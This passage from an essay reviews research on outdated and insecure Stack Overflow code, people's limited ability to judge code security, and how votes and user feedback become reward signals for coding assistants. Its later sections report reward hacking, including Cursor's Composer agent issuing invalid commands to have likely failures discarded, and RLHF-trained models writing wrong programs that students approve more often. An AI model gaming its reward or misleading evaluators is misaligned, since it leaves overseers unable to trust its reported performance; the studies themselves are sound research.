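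Most of the missed edits were harmless. The researchers searched comments and edit notes for signs of a fix and read the candidates. Of the 2,109 projects with outdated code, they found 43 that lacked a correction available on Stack Overflow. In 38 of these, the missing correction addressed a security weakness, while the other five lacked only ordinary bug fixes. Developers had copied the 43 projects on GitHub an average of 1,085 times each, so the flaws may have spread further.

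In one case, a developer working on Lucene-Solr, a widely used search engine from the Apache Software Foundation, added code in January 2012 that matched a Stack Overflow answer last edited in 2011. The code processed XML files in a way that could let an attacker read confidential data. A commenter pointed this out almost ten years after the 2011 edit, and the answer was corrected in March 2021. Lucene-Solr still contained the old version when the researchers looked.

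The order of events could be reconstructed for 29 such incidents. In 17 of them, the code was copied into the project before anyone raised the problem on Stack Overflow. The first warning came a median of 815 days later, and a few very long delays raised the average to 1,060 days. In the other 12, a warning had already been there for more than a year on average. Better checking when copying could have prevented these 12 incidents, but catching the problem in the other 17 would have required someone to keep watching the answer, often for years.

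Thirteen of the 43 projects missed the fix even though they included a link to the Stack Overflow post. When the researchers reported the problems, developers of 33 projects fixed them, and developers of three replied that their projects were no longer maintained. This suggests that the maintainers were willing to fix their code but had no convenient way to learn that it needed fixing. Jallow and colleagues recommend tools that monitor copied snippets for new warnings, as existing tools do for software libraries.

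Less active projects may be harder to repair. In *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) reviewed C++ code from 1,325 answers that GitHub projects had linked to, and judged 99 snippets in 69 answers vulnerable. They sent 174 reports to projects that seemed to have reused this code and received 15 replies. Nobody disputed the flaws, but only two developers had fixed them. Eight left the code alone, arguing that nobody could attack it because it would not be exposed online.

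The abstract of that study gives a much larger figure, 2,859 GitHub projects that reused the vulnerable snippets, but this counts links to the 69 answers. A link doesn't show which version a developer copied, or whether they copied the flawed part. When Verdi and colleagues searched the linked files for signs of the flaws, they found 287 that might contain them, and 253 of these were still uncorrected. Before discussing the snippets, the reviewers often disagreed about which ones were vulnerable. The most common category of flaw was "bad coding practices", so not all of these flaws would help an attacker.

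### Obsolete, deprecated and insecure code

Copied code can also age without anyone finding a security flaw in it. Advice is obsolete when something better has replaced it or when it no longer works, even if no maintainer has formally deprecated the functions it uses. Obsolete, deprecated and insecure code often overlap, but code can be any one of these without being the others:

- C++ programmers have had better random number generators than `rand()` since 2011, so advice to use it is obsolete. The language has never formally deprecated it, though, and it is safe for rolling dice in a game. It would be insecure for generating passwords.
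- In 2021 Java's maintainers deprecated the Security Manager, a feature that restricts what a program may do, without providing a replacement. An old answer about how to set it up was still the best advice available, and following it did not create a vulnerability.
- The empty trust manager in the certificate example uses only functions that Java still supports, and it works as well as ever. It is neither obsolete nor deprecated, only insecure.

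*An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) collected 52,177 answers with comments containing words such as "outdated" or "deprecated". A manual check suggested that about three quarters of the answers were obsolete. In 58.4% of cases the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so the advice was probably already out of date when it was posted.

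That does not show that most obsolete answers on the site were obsolete when posted, because other users read a new answer closely on its first day, while an answer that becomes obsolete six years later may never get a comment. The figures are also weak evidence of how common obsolete advice is. Commenters had flagged only 0.36% of answers about Node.js, the topic with the highest rate.

Pointing out in a comment that an answer was obsolete seldom led to a correction. In a sample of 669 answers that the researchers confirmed as obsolete, users updated 20.5% and posted a new answer in 6.3% of cases, after an average delay of 118 days. In the full collection, 44% of the flagged answers were marked as accepted, and the researchers found no case in which the asker had moved the mark to another answer after the comment. In 45% of the sampled cases, readers could have found an updated solution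 in the comments.

About 64% of the obsolete answers in the sample still worked with older software. This is one reason to keep them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest labelling answers with the versions they apply to. It also means running the code often won't show that it is out of date.

Programmers can also misuse a function that is fully up to date. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) compared 217,818 Stack Overflow posts with typical usage patterns learned from more than 380,000 Java projects on GitHub, and found possible violations in about 31% of the posts. For example, the code might leave out a necessary check or call functions in the wrong order, which could make a program crash or fail to release memory and files. Accepted and upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable.

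The 31% includes code that departs from normal practice only because its author wanted a short example. The figure also depends on the assumption that what most programmers do is correct, which is itself a kind of popularity test. The researchers also checked the patterns against the documentation. According to *Augmenting Stack Overflow with API Usage Patterns Mined*, which describes a tool built on this work, they inspected 245 patterns for 100 popular Java functions and kept 180 as correct.

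### Outdated functions in code from AI assistants

Coding assistants can reproduce outdated practices without copying any particular answer. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) reports that every AI model it tested sometimes used deprecated functions when completing unfinished code. How often they did so depended on the surrounding code and on how the library had changed.

By the time a function is replaced, the text used to train models already contains many examples of the old usage. Suppose programmers publish 1,000 new uses of a function every year for ten years, and its maintainers then replace it. Even if everyone switches immediately, the training text for a model trained two years later will contain 10,000 examples of the old function and 2,000 of the new one. If only half of them switch, it will contain 11,000 and 1,000. The deprecation notice may appear in just a few places, and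 it will be missing from the training text of any model whose training ended before the change.

Copying worsens the imbalance between old and new versions of code in a model's training data. In the study by Jallow and colleagues, the average outdated snippet appeared in 12 different files, and no project had updated its copies from Stack Overflow. Training data that includes those files contains many copies of the old version, even if the Stack Overflow answer now shows the new one.

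An assistant is also likely to suggest an old function if the rest of the file uses the library in the old way. Sometimes the old function is the right choice, because a project that depends on an older version of the library may not be able to use the replacement. Always choosing the newest function could break such a project, so the assistant needs the project's library version to choose correctly.

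A model doesn't necessarily write the code that was most common in its training text, because its makers can give recent code more weight or train it further on current examples. Models have also improved a lot since 2024, and a coding agent can check which version of a library a project has installed, look up its documentation and run the code it writes. Running the code exposes calls to functions that the library has removed, but a deprecated function may produce only a warning or no warning at all, so the agent has less reason to change it.

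Supplying current documentation helps most when the model's training data doesn't cover a change, such as one made after training. The documentation can give the new function's name, its inputs and what it replaces. But it has to match the version the project uses, and the model has to follow it even when the surrounding code conflicts with it. Documentation also doesn't help with old copies elsewhere in the project unless someone asks the assistant to look for them.

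Up-to-date documentation doesn't guarantee secure code either. An assistant could follow Java's latest description of trust managers exactly and still leave `checkServerTrusted` empty. Sometimes the official replacement for an obsolete tool is also dangerous. Zhang and colleagues describe an answer that recommended `SoapFormatter`, a Microsoft tool for saving a program's data. Three minutes later, a commenter correctly noted that it was obsolete and recommended `BinaryFormatter`, with a link to a reference. Microsoft has since warned that `BinaryFormatter` can't be made safe for untrusted data, because an attacker could use it to run code. The company disabled it in .NET 9.

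## Can people judge the security of code when asked?

A person who upvotes insecure code on Stack Overflow may have missed the vulnerability, or may have noticed it and upvoted the code anyway because it solved the problem. The vote is the same in both cases, so scores can't show whether voters recognise insecure code.

In the studies of copied code, some developers used or kept code they knew was insecure, while others did not know enough to check the code they copied. A warning can help someone who overlooked a flaw, but someone who already knows about it probably needs a safe alternative that takes no extra work.

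Researchers can isolate the first failure by showing people two pieces of code that differ in security and asking which is more secure. Convenience shouldn't affect the answer, because the question isn't which code people would rather use. People who pick the wrong one or say the two are equally secure probably didn't see the difference.

### What developers notice

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, ran a test like this with 18 software developers. They used CodePrefBench, a set of paired code samples they had built to measure how well people and AI models judge code. In most pairs, one sample was verifiably better because it was correct, faster or more secure. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Nearly all of the 18 had more than two years of programming experience, and two thirds had a computer science degree,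 but they were generalists rather than security specialists.

The 207 security pairs came from Python code that static analysis, which examines code for flaws without running it, had flagged as vulnerable. The researchers asked GPT-4o to fix each sample, then ran the analysis again to make sure the warning had gone.

| Property judged | Pairs | Accuracy | Called a tie | Right when they chose a side (derived) |
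|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9% | 18.8% | about 93% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9% | 10.6% | about 78% |
| Security | 207 | 59.7% | 73.9% | about 87% |

The accuracy figure for security is easy to misread, because the researchers gave half a point for every tie. A panel that called every pair a tie would have scored 50%. Since the developers called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure, we can work out how well they did on the other 26.1%. If *x* is the share they got right when they chose a side, then

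0.597 = 0.5 × 0.739 + 0.261*x*

and *x* is about 0.87. In whole pairs, that is 153 ties, 47 right answers and 7 wrong ones. Liu and colleagues don't give this figure themselves, but it follows from the ones they do give, as do the other two in the last column.

The developers picked out the secure sample in only 23% of pairs, compared with about 75% for the correct sample and 70% for the faster one. They usually saw no difference in security, but when they did see one, they were usually right about which sample was safer. By contrast, they seldom called a tie on efficiency, but more than a fifth of their efficiency choices were wrong.

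The developers did not seem to realise how much they were missing. None of them ever rated their confidence as low, although they had that option. For security, they reported high confidence in 81% of cases and very high confidence in the other 19%, so they must have been confident about many of the ties too. They were not rushing, as they spent about nine minutes on each security or efficiency pair, compared with just under seven on each correctness pair. Some noted that they could check correctness by testing the code by hand, but that efficiency and security were hard to assess without specialist knowledge.

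In one pair, both samples used the Unix program `ps` to look up a running process by its number. One called it through `os.popen`, which passes the whole command to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If an attacker supplies `$(rm -rf *)` instead of a process number, the shell runs it and deletes files. The other sample used `subprocess.run`, which starts `ps` directly and passes it the same input as plain text. All three developers preferred the sample that used `os.popen`.

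### How far to trust the ties

Some of the 153 ties may have been good judgements, because the "right" answers came from the static analysis tool. Such a tool may flag SHA-1 even in code that only uses the fingerprint to spot duplicate files, where a stronger function makes little practical difference. The repaired sample may also be insecure even though the tool didn't flag it. But wrong labels would have to be very common to explain the result. If a quarter of the pairs were equally secure, and the developers called all of those ties, they would still have missed the difference in about 65% of the remaining pairs.

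The differences were also visible in the code. Several AI models of the time, given the same pairs, chose the secure sample more than 95% of the time. This evidence is weakened by the possibility that the models had learned the same rules of thumb as the analysis tool, such as "avoid `exec`". The result still suggests that a reader who knew those rules could have applied them.

The 87% covers only the 54 pairs in which the developers chose a side. Those were probably the easiest pairs, so we can't assume the developers would have done as well on the others if forced to choose. The figures also describe majority verdicts, so a single developer may have spotted a flaw and been outvoted.

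Ordinary voters probably notice less than these developers did, because nobody asks them to look for security problems and few spend nine minutes on an answer. A site that gave extra weight to informed warnings could identify insecure code better than its average voter, but a score counts every vote equally, including those of the many people who saw nothing wrong.

### What people prefer when both repairs work

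Another experiment comes closer to isolating preference. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed people pairs of patches (proposed code changes) for real vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. GPT-4o wrote one patch in each pair, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the other. Every patch passed tests that the vulnerable code failed, and the researchers checked by hand that it fixed the flaw without changing what the program did. Participants knew that both patches passed the tests, but not that AI had written them.

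The researchers recruited 111 Master's students from software security courses and 14 professionals from three companies. They analysed the answers of all 14 professionals and 79 of the students, after excluding students who failed most of the attention checks or did not agree to have their answers used for research. Each participant judged four pairs. One vulnerability let a specially made ZIP archive write files outside the intended folder, two could trap a program in an endless loop, and one could leak confidential files through an XML document.

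Participants rated how well they understood each patch and how well they thought it worked, then chose the more appropriate one. Four of the ratings helped to predict their choices. An extra point out of five multiplied the odds of choosing a patch by about 2.6 for preserving the program's existing behaviour, 2.5 for understanding how the patch removed the vulnerability, 2.1 for believing that it removed the vulnerability, and 1.9 for thinking that it needed no further changes. Understanding a security fix thus mattered about as much as believing that it worked.

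Participants also explained each choice in their own words, giving 372 answers. About 45% mentioned security, 36% mentioned how easy the code was to understand, 31% mentioned error handling or other program behavior, and 20% mentioned ease of maintenance. Many answers gave more than one reason. In 79 answers, the participant said the chosen patch fixed the vulnerability adequately or better than the other patch. One participant rejected a patch because it "still seems to have a security vulnerability", although it had passed the tests and the manual review.

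Some of these participants may have spotted real differences that the tests did not cover, such as an extra check on the input. Others probably saw a weakness that wasn't there. The questionnaire had no option for a tie, so people who saw no difference had to pick one and justify their choice. People may therefore give security as a reason for approving code even when they have no good evidence that it is safer.

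In seven answers, participants described a conflict between two things they wanted. Iannone and colleagues quote three of these answers, and in each the participant chose a patch that seemed stricter or more trustworthy over one that was clearer or better explained. This suggests that people will put security first if they see a difference and are thinking about security. But the instructions asked for the best repair of a known vulnerability, so the finding may not apply to a programmer who just wants to get rid of a connection error.

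### Students, professionals and labels

Professionals mentioned security less often than students did (27% of answers against 49%), but were more likely to praise good coding practices, such as clear variable names (14% against 3%). Both differences were statistically significant after correction for 30 comparisons. Professionals also mentioned ease of understanding more often (43% against 34%), but that difference was not significant.

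These answers don't show that professionals care less about security. The professionals knew that both patches had passed the tests, and Iannone and colleagues suggest that they took security for granted and compared the patches on other qualities. If so, they used the information sensibly. The sample is also tiny. The professionals' 14% represents eight answers, and since each person gave four, as few as two people could have written all eight.

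After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one patch and an AI model the other, then let them choose again. Participants switched in 12 of 186 cases (6%) when their chosen patch was labeled as human-written, and in 32 of 186 (17%) when it was labeled as AI-written. The code was the same, so the label alone seems to have changed some people's approval. All of this difference came from the students, who switched 10 times after a "human" label and 30 times after an AI one. Professionals switched twice in each condition, but with only 28 cases per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect among them.

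### Votes after running the program

Most of these judgements came from reading code, and even skilled programmers can misread what a program will do. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that runs the code before people vote. A user asks for a program, and two anonymous AI models each write one. The user can click through the results, edit the code and run it again, and then vote for one program, a tie or "both bad". The site shows the results only when both are ready, so that users don't favour a model for being faster.

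In five months, the site recorded more than 14,000 conversations. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, leaving out conversations in which the code never ran or the user made only one request. Many of the requests were for things people can judge by looking, such as web pages, games and diagrams. In the researchers' main example, two models write code for a photo gallery, and it is hard to tell which gallery is better from the code but easy once the pages are running.

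Votes like these can capture crashes, missing features, broken buttons and ugly layouts much better than votes on unexecuted code. They still reveal little about security, because a login page that lets attackers steal the user database looks exactly like one that doesn't. Users could also say why they preferred a program, but security is not among the reasons Zhuo and colleagues list, which are correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design.

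Running the code can even make insecure code look better. Anyone who ran both versions of OWASP's demonstration app without reading the code would naturally vote for the insecure one, because only that version displays the web page.

Zhuo and colleagues also tested whether AI models could predict the human votes. They call these reward models, although most were general-purpose models instructed to compare two programs. Each model had to choose the first program, the second or a tie, once from the conversation and code alone and again with the results of running the code, including screenshots.

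| Model | Agreement with human votes, code only | With execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Of the 15 models, 13 agreed with people more often when they had the execution results. The gains were largest for visual work, with Qwen2.5-VL-72B rising from 56% to 77% on diagrams. The two InternVL3 models got worse, which suggests that some models handled the extra material badly. These models are now old, so the size of the gains matters less than what the study measured, which was agreement with users who had seen the program run. If those users could not see a vulnerability, a model could match all their votes without being able to recognise insecure code. A developer who trained a coding assistant to score well with that model would be optimising for what users can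 see.

### Early studies of confidence in AI-assisted code

People who write code with an assistant also have to decide whether to approve the code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, most of them students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web.

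The group with the assistant produced secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks. On encrypting and decrypting text, 21% of its solutions were secure, compared with 43% of the other group's. On adding a record to a database, the figures were 36% and 50%. Results were mixed on the fifth task, which was in C.

The statistics only partly support Perry and colleagues' claim that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". Some individual comparisons were significant, including one showing that the assistant group more often wrote database code that an attacker could hijack. After the researchers adjusted for experience and security training, the overall difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. None of the five task-by-task differences was significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

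On every task, participants with the assistant rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, assistant users rated its security 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.0 for the others. One assistant user received code for signing messages that worked but was not fully secure. The participant added a missing library, wrote tests to see whether the code worked, and submitted it when it passed. Passing those tests gave the participant no reason to think the code was secure.

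People who produced secure code tended to trust the assistant less. On a task about restricting access to files, they rated their trust at 1.5, compared with 4.0 for people with insecure code. Distrust may have led them to check more carefully, or they may have known more to begin with. The groups were very small, with only about four assistant users solving that task securely.

Sandoval and colleagues had reached a more reassuring result with 58 students who wrote a shopping list program in C, some of them with help from a smaller version of Codex. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with the assistant produced security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the rest. This result conflicts less with that of Perry and colleagues than it may seem, because they also found no clear harm in C, the only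 language Sandoval and colleagues used.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues (2024) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to a sample of Stack Overflow questions. Participants who compared these answers with human ones still preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, largely because its answers were thorough and well written. They overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time. The study covered errors of every kind, not just vulnerabilities, but it recorded what participants missed separately from what they liked.

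### What later studies changed

More recent experiments have not confirmed that assistants make people's code less secure. Jost and colleagues asked 159 developers to build the login and link-management parts of a small website with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. They scored the working solutions from 0 to 5 for security. The average was 2.07 with free Gemini, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 without AI, but the differences were not significant. Insecure password storage was about half as common with Gemini, but well over 90% of the solutions in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, the attack that Spring Security's tokens prevent.

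More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code in that study. People with security training or experience scored slightly lower on average than everyone else (1.95 against 2.20), but the difference was not significant. The training could be as little as a single course, so the result is not evidence about specialists. One Gemini user with no security background admitted not knowing enough "to know if the code provided is insecure".

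*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that nearly re-created the certificate example. The researchers asked 44 professional developers to write Java code that opened an encrypted connection to a server, and to connect another program to Gmail. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers told everyone they would check the code for security.

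Every solution to the connection task worked, but none was fully secure. The researchers had already added the server's certificate to Java's trust store, so the normal check would have accepted it. Three people still wrote code that accepted every certificate, two of them without Copilot. None of the 44 solutions checked that the certificate belonged to the server the program was trying to reach, so an attacker could impersonate that server with a valid certificate for a different site. Of the 44, 37 also requested an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not name one. Requiring code to name a current version is strict, but the missing server check is a serious flaw on its own.

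Nobody wrote fully secure code for either task, but few participants recognised this. After the connection task, only four of the 44 disagreed with the statement that they had solved it securely. After the Gmail task, seven did. Three of these eleven responses came from people using Copilot and eight from people working alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people misjudged their code with or without an assistant, whereas Perry and colleagues had linked overconfidence to using one.

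The assistants in both studies are well behind those of late 2026, so the rates of insecure code may no longer hold, but people's difficulty judging that code has less to do with the model. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, reports that assistants leave security incomplete unless someone explicitly asks for it. People have no particular reason to ask if they don't notice that anything is missing.

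Only two of the 44 developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert and got code that accepted every certificate, with a note to replace this before real use. When the developer asked it to double-check the security, Copilot restored the normal certificate check. The other asked for a security review of working Gmail code and received several recommendations, including one to encrypt stored credentials, but ended the task without changing the code.

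## How approval becomes a training signal

A reward model usually learns from pairs of outputs, each labelled with the one people preferred. The labels don't record why people preferred it, so a voter who liked an answer's clear explanation and a voter who liked that it got rid of a certificate error produce the same label.

### From votes to labelled pairs

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a simple way of turning votes into such labels. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, took answers from Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow, and scored each one:

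score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote count scored −1. For each question, the researchers picked two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They skipped questions where every answer had the same score. This gave 5.8 million training pairs.

Suppose the question in the certificate example has two answers. The asker accepted the insecure one, which has 14 votes. Log₂(15) is about 3.9, which rounds to 4, and acceptance brings the score to 5. The safe answer has 5 votes, and log₂(6) is about 2.6, so it scores 3. The label says that the insecure answer is better. (The vote counts are the averages from the 2019 Java study, but the pair is invented.)

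Under this rule, accepting an answer adds one point, which has about the same effect as doubling its votes. If the asker had accepted the safe answer instead, both answers would have scored 4 and would not have formed a training pair.

This kind of training depends on how often insecure answers outrank secure ones, not by how much. An insecure answer with 1,000 votes scores 10, or 11 if accepted, but its label against the safe answer is the same as before. A few hugely popular insecure answers could therefore raise the average score in the Java study without much affecting the training.

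Askell and colleagues used the votes only as a first stage. They then trained the reward models further on smaller sets of more specific judgements, which could override what the models had learned from the forum. They started with the votes so that they would need fewer of these judgements, which are expensive to collect.

Alibaba's Qwen team later tried the idea on a larger scale in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. They had also tried votes from Reddit and Quora, but Stack Exchange votes produced better reward models.

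The models learned something about code from the votes. The researchers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on a small set of expert ratings, with and without the earlier vote stage. The vote stage raised accuracy from 70.5% to 78.8% on a test that involved telling correct Python programs from incorrect ones. This fits the idea that voters can see whether code works, but the test did not cover vulnerabilities.

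Models trained on votes also learn to rely on superficial features such as length. Early in training, the reward model matched voters' preferences in 82% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. More training narrowed the gap. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained to score highly on a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes produced longer and worse answers.

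None of this work tested whether votes make an assistant's code more or less secure. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk's *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring* (2024) used Stack Overflow answers about Python but removed all those with code blocks, because generated code was hard to grade. When the researchers trained a very small model with a reward based on the 2021 scoring rule, the model began repeating words and writing incoherent sentences.

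### What happens when people are indifferent to security

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for working out scores from paired comparisons. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A, and a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible.

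Now suppose A is secure and B is insecure, but they are equally good in every other way. Let *q* be the share of comparisons in which people prefer the secure one. Setting the formula equal to *q* and solving for the difference in scores gives

r(secure) − r(insecure) = ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

If people choose at random, *q* is 0.5 and the difference is zero. If they choose the secure code 40% of the time, it scores about 0.41 points lower than the insecure code.

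Developers then train the assistant to get higher scores. They usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a model that pursues the score alone can drift into strange outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. A number called β sets the strength of this penalty, and a smaller β lets the assistant change more. The best possible trade-off between score and penalty has a known form:

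new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Comparing secure with insecure outputs then gives

new odds of secure code = old odds × (*q* / (1 − *q*))^(1/β)

If the original model writes secure code 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. With *q* = 0.4 and β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds by (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13, which reduces them to about 0.2. The assistant then writes secure code 16% of the time. The table shows the result for other values, always starting from 60%.

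| How often people prefer the secure code (*q*) | Secure share after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 16% |
| 48% | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 52% | 62% | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% | 92% |

If raters are indifferent between secure and insecure code, training leaves the mix of the two unchanged. Raters who don't notice vulnerabilities therefore won't make the assistant's code less secure, but they won't correct the flaws it learned from its training text. Even a slight preference can shift the mix when β is small, because training then amplifies it.

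The amplification can also favour secure code. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, developers picked the more secure of two samples about 60% of the time, with ties split evenly. Training on such judgements with β = 0.2 would raise the secure share from 60% to about 92%. But those developers were judging security, which is very different from voting on whether an answer solved a problem.

A few experts among the raters may not be enough. Suppose one rater in ten always prefers the secure code, while the other nine choose the insecure version 55% of the time. Then *q* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505, and the secure share hardly changes. The experts have cancelled out the others' mild bias, but the reward model is trained without any information about which choices were better informed.

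*q* is unknown for real approval signals. The Java vote data suggest that it may be close to 0.5 overall, though the votes were on answers to different questions. It is probably lower when the insecure option saves work, as when askers accepted the advice to turn off Spring Security's protection, but then the preference also reflects convenience, not security alone.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

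The calculation assumes that the reward model can distinguish secure code from insecure code. If it can't, both get the same score on average, whichever people preferred. The reward model may also respond to a feature that correlates with security. The safe repair in the certificate example is slightly longer than the insecure one, so a reward model that gives higher scores to long answers might favour it because of its length.

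The formula also describes the end point of ideal training. Developers generally stop earlier, which makes the shift smaller, and they may combine approval with other rewards. The size of the shift depends on how the scores are scaled, too. Wang and colleagues' method generates several outputs for each request, subtracts their average score and divides by the spread of the scores. If the outputs differed only in security, this would make even a tiny difference in score count as much as a large one. Outputs usually differ in many other ways, so security would account for only a small part of the spread.

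Finally, a model can produce more than the two outputs that people compare. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. A model produces three outputs with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. People have compared only the first two, and they preferred the first. Training can fit this preference perfectly by changing the probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8. This eliminates the rejected output, but it also makes the preferred one less likely and the one nobody judged more likely. If the first output were the safe certificate repair and the third were another way of skipping the check, training on a preference for secure code would have made the assistant's code less secure.

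Yin and colleagues conclude that comparisons are most useful for qualities such as speed, where a better solution may always exist. For correctness and security, where they think a good solution can be verified, they recommend training the model to imitate good examples.

### Training against a limited check

The calculation treats people's judgement as fixed, but the assistant's outputs change during training and may become harder to judge. Wen and colleagues tested this with programming problems from the APPS collection, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. They counted a program as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

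The researchers did not have enough human judgements to train a reward model for code, so they looked for an automatic substitute. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, meaning the ones that the untrained model passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, slightly below the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. True correctness, as measured by the full set of tests, had a correlation of 0.49 with people's verdicts.

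Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgments.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The second row of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares incorrect programs with other incorrect programs.

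The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 for the original model's) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's programs were harder to check. They had more tangled logic, fewer separate functions, and fewer of the obvious slips that students looked for first. Some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

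A control experiment suggests that the limited check caused the problem. When the researchers rewarded the model only for passing every test, it wrote correct programs more often, and the students' tendency to approve wrong ones rose much less.

The study was small, and its 7-billion-parameter model was far weaker than today's assistants. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes after the training, but with so few people the p-value was 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. More time or expertise might have changed the result. The problems were competition puzzles, and nobody checked the code for vulnerabilities.

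The mechanism probably also applies to security, since training against any incomplete check favours whatever passes it. A person checking a fix for a certificate error would most likely open a connection and see whether the error had gone. An empty trust manager always passes that test, while a clumsy attempt at the safe fix might fail it. Training can therefore favour the insecure fix without any intent to deceive on the model's part.

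### Learning from what users keep

Some companies skip the paid raters and learn from their customers. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described two such systems. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

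0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward is more complicated, but the method worked as intended. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Under the simplified reward, a vulnerability matters only if it changes the chance that the user accepts the suggestion, so insecure and secure suggestions that users accept equally often earn the same reward.

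The second system is Composer, Cursor's coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards and updates the model. Cursor tests each new version for regressions before release, and the whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has since released Composer 2 and 2.5, so these gains apply to an older model.

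The agent also found two ways to get better rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, for instance when trying to read a file, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed how rarely the agent was editing and changed the reward.

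Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that learning from live use gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to do and will object, so each attempt at cheating becomes a kind of bug report. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

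This argument works well for failures that users experience. An agent that keeps asking pointless questions will annoy people, and their annoyance will show up in the data. But the harm from insecure code usually comes too late to affect the feedback. Users usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, whereas warnings about copied Stack Overflow code could take years to appear.

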